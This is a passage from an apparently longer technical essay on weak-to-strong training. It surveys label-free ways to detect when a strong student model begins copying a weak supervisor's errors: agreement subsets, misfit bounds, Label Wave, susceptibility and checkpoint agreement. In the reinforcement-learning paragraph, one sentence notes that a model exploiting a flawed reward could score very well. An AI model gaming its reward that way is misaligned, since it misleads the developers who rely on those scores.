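| Starting point | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.785 | 0.845 |
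| The student learns more of the task | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| The student copies more errors | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The same rise in agreement can accompany a 1.5-point gain or a 1.5-point loss in accuracy. Agreement is sc + (1 − s)e, whereas accuracy rises with sc and falls as (1 − s)e grows. If both terms are growing, accuracy starts to fall when (1 − s)e begins to grow faster than sc, even though agreement keeps rising.

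The supervisor's accuracy and the agreement rate together do not determine e or the student's accuracy. With s at 0.7 and agreement at 0.785, e could be anywhere from 0.28 to 1, and the student's accuracy anywhere from 0.485 to 0.915. With more than two possible answers, as in chess, a student can also reject a wrong label and still be wrong, so the accuracy formula gives only an upper limit.

### Fixing the subsets before training

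Measuring c and e separately requires true labels. Without them, an observer can still track the average loss on the disagreement subset, where the student's answer before fine-tuning differs from the weak label, and compare it with the loss on the agreement subset, which contains the remaining examples. The subsets have to stay fixed. If the observer redrew them at every step, each example would leave the disagreement subset as soon as the student adopted the weak label, so the loss on that subset would never reflect the copying.

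How many supervisor errors the disagreement subset contains depends on how good the student is at the start. With two possible answers, exactly one of the models is right on every disagreement, and on every agreement they are both right or both wrong. The whole difference in their accuracy therefore comes from the disagreements. If a is the student's starting accuracy and d is the share of examples on which the two differ, then:

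share of disagreements where the supervisor is wrong = 1/2 + (a − s)/(2d)

If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student starts at 75% accuracy and differs from it on 40% of examples, the supervisor is wrong on 56% of the disagreements. If the student instead starts at 55% and differs on 48%, the supervisor is wrong on only 34% of the disagreements, and adopting its labels would mostly improve the student. Burns and colleagues prompted models on seven language tasks without fine-tuning them, and accuracy was poor at most sizes and much better at the largest. Separating disagreements from agreements is therefore likely to be most useful for very capable students.

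If a student learns the task faster than it learns the supervisor's errors, its loss on the disagreement subset should fall early, as it adopts the correct weak labels, and then level off while it still rejects the wrong ones. A second fall would suggest that the student has started copying the errors, especially if its loss on the agreement subset barely changed at the same time.

However, a late fall in loss may also mean that the student is learning from correct labels that it found difficult. Suppose 1,000 examples include 400 disagreements, of which 225 are supervisor errors and 175 are the student's own mistakes. If the student adopts another 25 of the supervisor's labels, it could have corrected 25 mistakes or copied 25 errors. Agreement on the subset rises by the same amount either way.

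Studies of label noise in image classification show that models can learn correct labels late. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) includes a test on pictures of seven kinds of skin lesion, with about 20% of the training labels wrong. For two of the rarer kinds, the correctly labelled pictures had higher losses than most of the wrongly labelled ones. A training method that kept only low-loss examples discarded every correct example of those two kinds early on, and its accuracy on them was zero. A student that eventually learned such a class would show a late fall in disagreement loss while it was improving.

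A student can also start copying its supervisor's errors early in training. In *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, with 40% of the labels wrong. When they replaced the true class with a random one, the network fitted few wrong labels at first. When they always replaced a given class with the same wrong class, the network began fitting wrong labels sooner, and by the time training accuracy reached 50%, the losses on right and wrong labels overlapped heavily. They found a similar overlap on food photographs with real labelling errors. A weak supervisor that consistently confuses the same things might therefore produce one continuous fall in disagreement loss, with no plateau to separate learning from copying.

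The average loss can fall sharply without any answer changing. If the student raises its probability for a weak label from 0.01 to 0.05, for example, the loss drops from 4.6 to 3.0, but the student still predicts a different label. Plotting the share of adopted labels beside the loss shows whether the answers have changed. If the weak labels are probabilities, the loss stays above zero even when the student matches them exactly. For a label of 0.8, the minimum cross-entropy is 0.50, so the observer should subtract this minimum before comparing the two subsets.

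Making the same split on weakly labelled examples held out of training also helps. If the disagreement loss falls only on the training examples, the student is memorising individual labels. If it falls on both sets, the student has learned a pattern, which may come from the task or from the supervisor's errors.

No published experiment on weak-to-strong training appears to have tested this signal directly, by fixing in advance the set of examples where student and supervisor disagree and comparing a late fall in loss on that set with the point where the student stops correcting its supervisor. The nearest evidence comes from Burns and colleagues, who plotted agreement between student and supervisor over the course of training on three datasets. The shape of the curves differed with the kind of error in the labels. They also measured agreement separately on the supervisor's right and wrong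 answers, but they did so for finished students, and the measurement requires true labels.

Goel and colleagues measured how similar each student was to its supervisor before weak-to-strong training began. Less similar pairs gained more, which suggests that initial disagreement indicates how much a student can gain. But they trained with the confidence loss and did not track which disagreements the student kept. The same two subsets could also be used to compare gradients.

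### Misfit and the guaranteed gain

*Misfit* is the average distance between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. An observer can compute it on any inputs, with or without true labels, and under certain conditions it puts a limit on the student's error. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

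All three quantities are average squared differences. The proof makes no assumption about the supervisor, but it requires three things of the student:

- The functions it can learn form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. This holds when training adjusts only a final linear layer.
- The truth is one of those functions, a condition called realizability.
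- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor over all inputs, not just over a sample.

The argument is geometric. Let f be the truth, w the supervisor and g the trained student, and write ⟨·,·⟩ for the average product of two functions. Expanding the supervisor's squared error gives:

‖w − f‖² = ‖w − g‖² + ‖g − f‖² + 2⟨w − g, g − f⟩

The inequality follows if the last term cannot be negative. Moving the student a small fraction t of the way towards the truth keeps it inside the set, because the set is convex. The move cannot bring the student closer to the supervisor, because g was already the closest function in the set. The squared distance from the supervisor changes by 2t⟨w − g, g − f⟩ + t²‖g − f‖². For very small t the second part is negligible, so ⟨w − g, g − f⟩ must be zero or positive.

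The two-component example from the previous section illustrates the theorem. The truth is one unit of component A, and the supervisor has learned 0.8 of A and 0.4 of an irrelevant component B, for an error of 0.20. A student that can represent only A learns 0.8 of A. Its misfit is 0.16 and its error is 0.04, which is the supervisor's error minus the misfit. A student that can represent both components copies the supervisor, so its misfit is zero and its error stays at 0.20.

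During training, though, misfit is a poor guide to the student's error. For a student trained with squared loss, misfit is the training loss measured on new inputs. In the example, both kept falling after the student's error had begun to rise. The inequality can also fail early in training. At time 1 the misfit was 0.24 and the supervisor's error was 0.20, so the inequality would require the student's error to be negative. The theorem does not yet apply then, because the student is still far from the function closest to the supervisor.

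The same difficulty arises when comparing finished students. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and misfit drops from 0.10 to 0.05, the guaranteed upper limit on the student's error rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The student's actual error could still fall, say from 0.09 to 0.06, because both values are within their limits. Lower misfit therefore reduces the guaranteed gain but does not necessarily reduce accuracy.

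Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for students that can only approximate the truth and see a limited number of labels. If the best available student has a squared error of ε, the limit loosens in proportion to √ε. An ε of 0.01 could loosen it by about 0.1, enough to cancel the guarantee in the example above. The allowance for limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

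Most tasks in weak-to-strong experiments use cross-entropy, not squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the inequality to Bregman divergences, a family of distance-like measures that includes the KL divergence. In this version, the student's cross-entropy against the truth is at most the supervisor's cross-entropy minus KL(student‖supervisor).

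This result requires training that minimises KL(student‖supervisor), but ordinary fine-tuning minimises KL(supervisor‖student), so the guarantee doesn't cover a student trained in the usual way. If the supervisor gives an answer a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.5, KL(supervisor‖student) is 0.64 and KL(student‖supervisor) is 1.61. The result also requires a convex set of predictions, which the probabilities from a single linear classifier don't form. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by training a weighted average of k classifiers, which adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

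Tests of the method used GPT-2 to supervise three larger versions of itself on four language datasets, and an older image model to supervise two newer ones. Each frozen student had 100 classifiers on top of it. On the language datasets, larger students had higher misfit and lower test loss. On three of the four, accuracy never fell as student size increased, although the theorem does not cover accuracy.

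However, the gain in loss was consistently smaller than the misfit. It should have been at least as large, apart from the small allowance for k. The main reason appears to be that the students could not represent the truth exactly, since even those trained on true labels had substantial test loss. When Mulgund and Pabbaraju measured error against the best available student instead of the truth, misfit and gain matched much more closely. These results, like the inverse scaling in Burns and colleagues' experiments, compare different students at the end of training, so they do not show what a fall in misfit means within one run.

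Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that unlimited unlabelled data would not help. For squared error, the student's gain over its supervisor is:

gain = ‖w‖² − ‖g‖² − 2⟨f, w − g⟩

The first two terms depend only on predictions, which anyone can observe. The last term depends on how the truth correlates with the difference between supervisor and student.

In one of their examples, three independent features, u, z and v, each take the value +1 or −1 with equal probability. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v. The student can use only u and z, so it learns 2u + z, and its misfit is 1. If the truth is u/2 + v, the supervisor's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25. If the truth is −u/2 − v, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25. The predictions and misfit are the same in both cases, but the student's error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in the first and 3 lower in the second. Charikar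 and colleagues' theorem applies to neither case, because the truth depends on v, which the student cannot represent, but an observer cannot know that without true labels.

### Stopping when training error reaches the noise rate

Researchers working on label noise have proposed several stopping rules that don't require any correct labels. They tested these rules on image classifiers trained for many epochs, not on strong models trained by weak supervisors.

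The simplest stopping rule is the noise-rate rule that Song and colleagues describe. If 30% of the training labels are wrong, training stops when the student disagrees with 30% of all the labels. A student that fitted every correct label before any wrong one would then have c = 1 and e = 0. At its best, the simulated student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* came close to this.

Agreement on the training set can equal s in other ways, though. By the formula above, the two are equal whenever s(1 − c) = (1 − s)e, meaning that the student has missed as many correct labels as it has copied errors. With s at 0.7, a student with c = 0.85 and e = 0.35 meets this condition, and its accuracy is 0.79. If further training would raise c to 0.95 and e to 0.40, its accuracy would rise to 0.845, so the rule would have stopped training too soon.

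Song and colleagues justify the rule on the grounds that the best stopping point is where precision, the share of fitted labels that are correct, equals recall, the share of correct labels that the student has fitted. If a label counts as fitted when the student's current answer matches it, precision is sc divided by agreement and recall is c, so the two are equal exactly when agreement is s. The rule does find this point, but accuracy need not peak there. Song and colleagues report that the rule did worse than stopping at the lowest error on a correctly labelled validation set, and they used such a set for their main results. The noise-rate rule also requires the supervisor's accuracy, which ordinarily takes true labels to estimate.

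### Stopping when training accuracy settles down

*Identifying Training Stop Point with Noisy Labeled Data* (Kamabattula, Devarajan and colleagues, 2020) avoids the need for a noise rate by tracking how much training accuracy changes from one epoch to the next. In the experiments, accuracy on the given labels fluctuated widely while the network was learning mostly from correct labels, then fluctuated less as it began to fit the wrong ones.

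The algorithm adds up the rises in each block of about five epochs, does the same for the falls, and rescales both series to have an average of zero. The first block in which a series drops below zero marks one edge of a "stop region". The algorithm then picks the point in that region with the largest accumulated gains in training accuracy, after a penalty for epochs that gain very little.

The chosen point gave higher test accuracy than the noise-rate rule in 19 of 24 combinations of network, dataset and noise, tied in one and did worse in four. The results below include two of the best and two of the worst. "Next class" means each wrong label was the class after the true one.

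| Wrong labels | Network | Best checkpoint | Training-accuracy rule | Noise-rate rule | No early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% random | ResNet110 | 75.9% | 75.9% | 70.7% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% next class | 9-layer network | 81.8% | 81.8% | 79.2% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% random | 9-layer network | 52.0% | 42.1% | 47.6% | 29.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% next class | ResNet32 | 42.9% | 33.2% | 38.6% | 38.1% |

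In the last row, the rule did worse than not stopping at all. On animal photographs with human errors in about 8% of the labels, it picked the best checkpoint for the 9-layer network and one within 1.2 points of the best for ResNet32.

Smaller changes in training accuracy can have other causes. Kamabattula and colleagues cut the learning rate at epochs 20, 30 and 40 in most runs, which makes the changes smaller whether or not any labels are wrong. With a constant rate or later cuts, the rule still stopped training near the best point on CIFAR-10. But on data with no wrong labels, it also chose a stopping point, around where test accuracy levelled off. The rule therefore seems to detect that learning has slowed, which also happens when a student has no wrong labels to copy.

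The method would also be hard to use as a live warning, because rescaling the sums requires the whole run, which is 200 epochs in these experiments. It can therefore only select a saved checkpoint afterwards. Students in weak-to-strong experiments often train for only one or two epochs, so an adaptation would have to use blocks of steps instead of epochs, which nobody appears to have tried.

### Stopping by held-out weak labels

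Early stopping on held-out weak labels can work if the supervisor's errors are random. A student cannot predict random errors on examples it has not seen, so it is equally accurate on the examples with right and wrong labels. If its accuracy is a, then c = a and e = 1 − a, and the agreement formula becomes:

agreement = (1 − s) + (2s − 1)a

With s at 0.7, agreement is 0.3 + 0.4a. It peaks when accuracy does, but a five-point fall in accuracy lowers agreement by only two points.

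Toner and Storkey (2024) give the formula for any number of classes in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*. They tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after randomly changing 36% of the labels. The formula predicts that agreement with the held-out labels will be 0.04 + 0.6a, where a is the network's accuracy on the true labels. The measured agreement followed this line almost perfectly from epoch to epoch.

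They also proved that there is no such guarantee for any other kind of noise. Unless every wrong class is equally likely and the error rate is the same for all inputs, there is some set of models in which the one that agrees best with the noisy labels is not the most accurate. In one test, they replaced 42% of the labels according to a fixed pairing of classes and used held-out noisy labels to choose the depth of a decision tree. The chosen tree was 18 points less accurate than the best one.

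Neural networks did much better than this result suggests. On the same data, a network's accuracy and its agreement with the noisy labels peaked at almost the same epoch. Across ten noisy datasets and six loss functions, stopping by noisy labels matched stopping by correct labels in 93% of cases. Toner and Storkey's criterion for a match was generous, since it required only that the ranges of the two results across three runs overlap. In one case, averages of 53.9% and 75.1% counted as a match because the first result varied so much between runs.

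This is partly because most of their noise was *class-preserving*, meaning that the true class remained the most likely label for every input. When they raised the noise beyond that point, the two ways of stopping immediately gave different results.

Ma and colleagues' benchmark of medical images shows a similar pattern with more realistic errors. They drew each wrong label from the mistakes a trained classifier tended to make, and chose partly at random which images to mislabel. On slides of colon tissue with 50% noise, ordinary training reached 76.6% at its best epoch, 76.3% at the epoch chosen by validation on noisy labels, and 56.5% at the end. With 90% noise, the chosen epoch reached only 11.1%, below both the best epoch (20.8%) and the last (15.1%), so stopping there was worse than not stopping early.

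A weak supervisor's errors are less random than any of these. A trained model always gives the same answer to the same input, so wherever it is wrong, the wrong label is the most likely one. Its errors therefore fail the class-preserving condition on every example in the supervisor-wrong subset, even if it is right 95% of the time overall. But they may still act like random noise if the student cannot distinguish those examples from similar ones that the supervisor gets right. Whether noisy validation works depends on how much of the error pattern the student can learn.

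Burns and colleagues ran a small experiment that separates systematic errors from random ones. They trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal features for SciQ questions, letting the student use all the features and the supervisor only some. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it ended up barely more accurate than the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, finishing close to the accuracy this supervisor had before they added the noise.

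Held-out labels of this mixed kind would favour the same outcome. Suppose a supervisor is right on 80% of two-answer questions, and chance then flips 10% of its labels. An exact copy of the supervisor would agree with 90% of the held-out labels, while a student that answered every question correctly would agree with only 74%. Early stopping on these labels would therefore select the copy. This may explain why, on Burns and colleagues' language datasets, stopping by weak labels gave a PGR about 10 points lower than stopping by true labels did. Trusted labels could help to close that gap.

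## Unstable predictions and the speed of learning random labels

Loss and agreement both compare a student's predictions with its supervisor's labels. Research on label noise offers two other measurements that need no true labels: how often the student's predictions change during training, and how quickly it learns random labels. Their developers tested them mostly on small image classifiers, and nobody appears to have tried either on a strong language model trained by a weak supervisor.

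### Counting changed predictions

Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, proposed a stopping rule called *Label Wave*. It counts the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch. If ŷᵢ(t) is the network's prediction for example i after epoch t, the number of prediction changes (PC) is:

PC(t) = number of training examples i with ŷᵢ(t) ≠ ŷᵢ(t − 1)

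The formula does not involve the labels, so a change from wrong to right counts the same as a change from right to wrong. An average over the last k epochs smooths the count:

PC′(t) = (PC(t) + PC(t − 1) + … + PC(t − k + 1)) / k

The algorithm then looks for the first local minimum:

1. Train for a fixed number of steps, such as one epoch, and compute PC′.
2. If PC′ is the lowest so far, save the network and set a counter to zero. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
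3. Stop when the counter reaches a chosen limit, called the patience, and return the saved network.

Suppose Label Wave runs with no smoothing and a patience of three, and the counts for six successive epochs are 9,000, 6,000, 5,000, 5,400, 6,100 and 6,800. Training stops after the sixth epoch, and the rule returns the network from the third, which had the lowest count. Label Wave therefore picks a good checkpoint afterwards and does not predict when the counts will start to rise.

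In the experiments, the count first fell while the network was learning the patterns that most examples share. It began to rise at about the point where test error was lowest and the network started to fit many wrong labels. It fell again as the network shifted towards memorising the labels of individual examples, so the rule uses the first minimum and not the lowest value of the whole run.

Fitting a random wrong label can disturb other predictions because the same parameters produce all of them. If a photograph of a deer is labelled "cat", training on it also raises the probability of "cat" for similar photographs of deer, most of which have the right label. Training on those pushes the probability back down. If the two classes are almost tied for a photograph, its predicted class may switch each time, until the network learns enough incidental detail to treat the mislabelled photograph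 separately.

Yuan and colleagues found that the instability was widespread. After test error passed its minimum, fewer than half of the correctly labelled examples stayed correctly classified for eight consecutive epochs.

### How well Label Wave chooses a checkpoint

The main results cover 42 settings with different datasets, networks, optimizers and kinds of noise. The reported gap between the chosen network and the most accurate one in the same run never exceeded 0.93 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 photographs with human labelling errors, for example, the chosen network scored 76.0% and the best 76.2%. On the only text dataset, a collection of news articles, the scores were 42.1% and 42.6%.

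These gaps are small, but the comparison leaves out the accuracy at the end of training, so it does not show how much a poor choice would have lowered accuracy. The figures also contain a mistake, since the chosen network's average accuracy is higher than the supposed maximum in two settings.

On CIFAR-10 with 40% random errors, Yuan and colleagues compared Label Wave with early stopping on held-out noisy labels. Label Wave reached 81.6%, against 78.9% for validation, which held out 20% of the data. Most of this advantage came from training on more images. When it too trained on only 80% of the images, Label Wave reached about 79.5%, roughly half a point better than validation.

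In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) tested their own version of Label Wave on a small network that classified handwritten digits. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each rule lost compared with the best epoch.

| Wrong labels (random) | Last epoch | 1,000 noisy validation labels | Label Wave, no smoothing | Label Wave, 3-epoch average | Label Wave, 5-epoch average |
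|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 30.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 52.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 66.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 5.6 |

The replication supports the original claim and adds the missing comparison with the last epoch. Smoothing delayed the stopping point by about one epoch for every two epochs added to the average. The delay mattered most with 80% wrong labels, where accuracy dropped quickly after its peak. Changing the patience made no difference at any of these noise levels.

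Label Wave also worked when every wrong label was the class after the true one. It lost 0.9 points on the digits and 1.7 on pictures of clothing, while training to the last epoch lost 18.2 and 20.1. The experimenters still chose at random which images to mislabel, so the network could not predict from an image whether its label was wrong.

Prediction changes were much less useful for finding the wrong labels themselves. Baygorrea and Gomes ranked examples by how often the network's predictions for them changed in the first ten epochs. A wrongly labelled example ranked above a correctly labelled one only 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When changes were counted over 50 epochs and 20% of the labels were wrong, the figure rose to 93%, but by then the network had fitted most of the wrong labels.

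Yuan and colleagues say that Label Wave does not apply when labels contain little or no noise, or when strong regularization prevents the unstable stage. With entirely correct labels, Baygorrea and Gomes found that the median stopping point moved from epoch 12 to epoch 37 when the patience increased from three to ten. The choice of patience mattered little because accuracy was almost flat. Yuan and colleagues suggest that early stopping may be unnecessary when the unstable stage is absent. That reasoning may fail for a weak supervisor, because a student might copy the supervisor's errors without becoming unstable.

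### Susceptibility to random labels

The second measurement comes from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran, 2022). It begins with an example in which two copies of an image classifier learn to call a photograph of a deer a cat. The first copy had trained on correct labels, was 95.4% accurate and took 99 steps to adopt the wrong label. The second had trained on data with 50% label noise, was 58.4% accurate and took two steps.

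Repeating such a test throughout training would be slow, so they measure the effect of a single step. At each check, the experimenter copies the network, takes one training step on a small batch of inputs with random labels, and records how far the loss on that batch falls. The original network then continues its normal training. *Susceptibility* is the average fall over all checks so far:

ζ(t) = (1/t) · Σ [Φ(W(τ)) − Φ(W̃(τ + 1))], summed over τ = 1, …, t

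Here Φ is the loss on the randomly labelled batch, W(τ) the network's parameters at check τ, and W̃(τ + 1) the copy's parameters after the trial step. A high value means the network adapts easily to arbitrary labels.

Across several kinds of image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, susceptibility had a correlation of 0.884 with the share of wrong training labels that the networks fitted. In a ResNet, susceptibility and the fit to wrong labels rose sharply at the same time. In an EfficientNet, neither rose sharply, and susceptibility correctly favoured the last checkpoint.

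A network that always predicts the same class may also resist random labels, so low susceptibility alone does not identify a good network. Forouzesh and colleagues therefore selected networks with below-average susceptibility and above-average training accuracy. These had a mean test accuracy of 76.2%, against 77.9% for networks selected using true labels. Networks with high training accuracy but high susceptibility averaged 70.6%, and networks low on both averaged 52.5%.

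The thresholds are averages over a large collection of networks. A developer with one training run has no such collection and would have to look for a sudden rise in ζ instead. But ζ is averaged over the whole run, so a late rise is hard to see. If the first 100 checks average 0.10 and the next ten average 0.30, ζ only rises from 0.10 to 0.118. An average over recent checks would respond much faster.

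The learning rate also affects the measured fall in loss. With plain gradient descent, a trial step changes the parameters by −ηg, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss on the random batch. For a small step, the loss falls by about η‖g‖², so halving the learning rate halves the measured fall even if the network is unchanged. Using the same learning rate for every trial step would remove this effect.

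*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the network an extra output that predicts random labels. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet photographs with 10% wrong labels, a penalty based on this output reduced the fit to the wrong labels while the fit to the correct ones stayed high. This strengthens the evidence for a link between learning random labels and copying random errors, but again only for images.

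### Agreement between checkpoints of a language model

There is some evidence that language models go through the stages that Label Wave depends on. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models were trained on addition problems, some with wrong answers. By step 4,000 they correctly answered almost all the problems that had wrong training answers, and they memorised the wrong answers later. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that models learning arithmetic fitted wrong labels before right ones when every update used the whole training set.

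The most thorough recent test of a label-free selection rule on language models uses a different signal. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the answers of all the checkpoints saved during one run. For each prompt, they found the answer that the most checkpoints gave. A checkpoint's score is the share of prompts on which it gives that most common answer:

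checkpoint agreement = (prompts on which the checkpoint gives the most common answer) / (all prompts)

The rule selects the checkpoint with the highest score. It needs held-out prompts but no answers to them from a person or a supervisor.

Chang and colleagues tested the rule on 60 mathematics runs, using models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and on 12 new runs with common-sense questions. The table gives the average difference in test accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

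| Runs | Checkpoint agreement compared with lowest validation loss | Checkpoint agreement compared with last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Common sense | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |

Choosing a checkpoint by checkpoint agreement was clearly better than choosing by validation loss, but not clearly better than keeping the last checkpoint. Choosing by validation loss did worse than keeping the last checkpoint in both sets of runs. These models were trained on ordinary datasets, not on a weak supervisor's labels, so there may have been little decline in performance for any rule to avoid.

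Chance can easily create an apparent peak in accuracy. Chang and colleagues also split the test questions in half and used the true answers to one half to find the most accurate checkpoint. That checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half. A student whose measured accuracy peaks and then drops by a point may therefore not have become worse.

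With a weak supervisor, the most common answer would also depend on when the student began copying. Suppose a run has ten checkpoints, and the student first answers a question correctly, then switches to the supervisor's wrong answer. The most common answer is right if the student switches after the eighth checkpoint but wrong if it switches after the third, and in that case the rule will favour checkpoints that copy the error.

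Comparing checkpoints could also help a developer decide which examples to check with a few trusted labels. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) scores each example by how often earlier checkpoints disagree with the final one, giving more weight to later disagreements. An example would get a high score if the student abandoned a right answer late in training, but also if it had just learned the right answer.

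Reinforcement learning provides another signal, the reward for each answer. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) selects checkpoints by their rewards on the examples where the model is most uncertain. On mathematical problems, this matched or beat selection by validation. However, the method depends on a reliable reward, because a model that has learned to exploit a flawed one could score very well.

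### Training for less than one epoch

Label Wave compares predictions on the same examples after each epoch, which is impossible if training ends before the first epoch is over. A developer could instead record the student's answers to a fixed set of held-out prompts, which need no labels, every few dozen steps. For tasks with free-form answers, the developer would compare only the final answers and generate them without random sampling, since sampling would change the answers even if the student had stopped learning.

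The set of prompts must be fairly large. If 2% of answers change between checks, a set of 1,000 prompts gives about 20 changes, with a standard deviation of about four from the choice of prompts. A rise to 2.5%, or 25 changes, would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 10,000 prompts, the same rise would be from 200 to 250 changes, which is much larger than the standard deviation of about 14.

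Answers also change for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's errors. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) found that performance on many tasks fluctuated between checkpoints, and that combining several checkpoints reduced the fluctuations. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures the usual size of such fluctuations from the last few checkpoints of a run. A live monitor would need a baseline earlier, before the model stops correcting its supervisor. One option is to run the same training beforehand on a task with trusted labels and count how often answers change.

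The learning rate also complicates detection, because smaller updates change fewer answers. Fine-tuning often lowers the learning rate towards zero, which could hide a rise in instability. Baygorrea and Gomes found that Label Wave still worked with a falling learning rate, but their networks reached their best accuracy within the first few of 200 epochs, before the rate had fallen much. In a one-epoch run, instability might start to rise when the rate has already halved.

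The delay also matters more in a short run. With 20 checks in a single epoch, a patience of three delays the alarm by 15% of the training. Burns and colleagues' reward models often started to decline well before the end of their single epoch, so a delayed alarm could still save some computation, and the developer could return to the saved checkpoint.

Susceptibility needs fewer changes because it already works on single steps and held-out inputs. But it measures how readily a student memorises arbitrary labels, whereas a decline within the first epoch probably comes from the student learning a pattern in the supervisor's errors, which may not make random labels any easier to learn.

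### Errors that a student learns smoothly

Random errors make predictions unstable because similar examples get conflicting labels. Systematic errors may cause much less conflict. If a supervisor is usually wrong on long prompts, an update that fits its label on one long prompt also moves the student towards its labels on the others. Each prediction may change once, from right to wrong, and stay wrong.

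In that case, counting changes adds nothing to measuring agreement with the supervisor. On a task with two possible answers, let A be the number of predictions that change to the weak label between two checks, and B the number that change away from it. For a set of n examples:

prediction changes = A + B

rise in agreement = (A − B) / n

If no prediction changes back, B is zero and the number of changes is n times the rise in agreement, so only back-and-forth changes give the observer new information.

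The number of changed predictions can fail to reveal the turn. Suppose an observer checks the student's answers to 10,000 questions 50 times during training. The student adopts 100 correct weak labels before the first check, 98 before the second, and two fewer each time after that. It also copies 20 more of the supervisor's errors before every check. Its accuracy peaks at the 41st check, when the two numbers are equal. The number of changed predictions falls steadily from 120 to 22, with no minimum near the turn.

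*NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) provides the best evidence that real label errors affect language models differently from random ones. The researchers trained XLM-RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to find and classify names in news articles, using labels from several imperfect sources, including crowd workers, automatic rules and GPT-3.5. For comparison, they made artificial labels with the same rates of confusion between categories, but with the errors placed at random.

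With artificial errors, the model at first matched the correct labels better than the wrong ones it was training on, and memorised the errors much later. With real errors, it had no such early period and fitted the noisy labels from the start. Merdjanovska and colleagues attribute this to learnable patterns in the real errors. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) similarly notes that the errors people make when labelling photographs depend on features of the image, so networks may learn them without memorising individual examples.

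If copying begins immediately, even a perfect stopping rule can achieve little. Merdjanovska and colleagues used true labels to choose the best epoch and compared the result with ordinary training. They scored models by F1, which combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

| Training labels | Ordinary training | Best epoch, chosen with true labels | Training only on correctly labelled sentences |
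|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 63.6 | 75.7 |
| Average of all six noisy sets | 74.4 | 75.1 | 84.7 |

GPT-3.5's labels scored only 54.4 against the true labels on the training sentences, so the student seems to have corrected some of its supervisor's errors, although its own score comes from different sentences. It apparently did so without a phase of correction followed by a phase of copying. However, the team checked accuracy only at the end of each epoch, so they would have missed a peak within the first epoch.

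Label Wave's good results on human labelling errors do not contradict this, since a rule can choose a checkpoint close to the best one when accuracy hardly changes after its peak. Susceptibility also did well on human errors and on artificial errors that favoured particular classes, but those networks trained for many epochs, long enough to memorise individual labels as well as learn patterns.

The trial step could use the supervisor's labels on held-out examples from the disagreement subset instead of random labels. If the student learned these labels faster than it learned shuffled ones, it would have found some pattern in them. But that pattern could be the task itself, since some of the labels would be correct.

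## Gradient statistics

Susceptibility measures the effect of a single training step, whose direction and size come from a gradient. Gradients can also show which examples affect the student's training most and whether those examples change the student in the same direction.

The *per-example gradient* gᵢ is a vector with one entry for each of the student's parameters. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss on example i rises as that parameter increases, so training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The *norm* of a gradient, ‖g‖, is its length: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To compare two subsets, an observer averages the per-example gradients in each one and computes the cosine of the angle between the averages:

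cosine = ⟨g_A, g_D⟩ / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_D‖)

Here g_A is the mean gradient over the agreement subset, and g_D is the mean gradient over the disagreement subset, where the student's answer before fine-tuning differs from the weak label. The symbol ⟨·,·⟩ denotes the dot product. Computing these quantities does not require true labels.

A cosine of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. A small step of size η against g_A changes the average loss on the disagreement subset by about −η⟨g_A, g_D⟩. So if the cosine is positive, learning from the agreements also moves the student towards the weak labels it first rejected.

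### How fitted examples lose their weight

The simplest part of a gradient is its effect on the *logit*, the score from which the student computes a label's probability. With cross-entropy and a definite label, each example pushes its label's logit up by one minus the student's probability for that label. Suppose a training set has 850 agreement examples, to whose labels the student gives a probability of 0.9, and 150 disagreement examples, to whose labels it gives 0.1:

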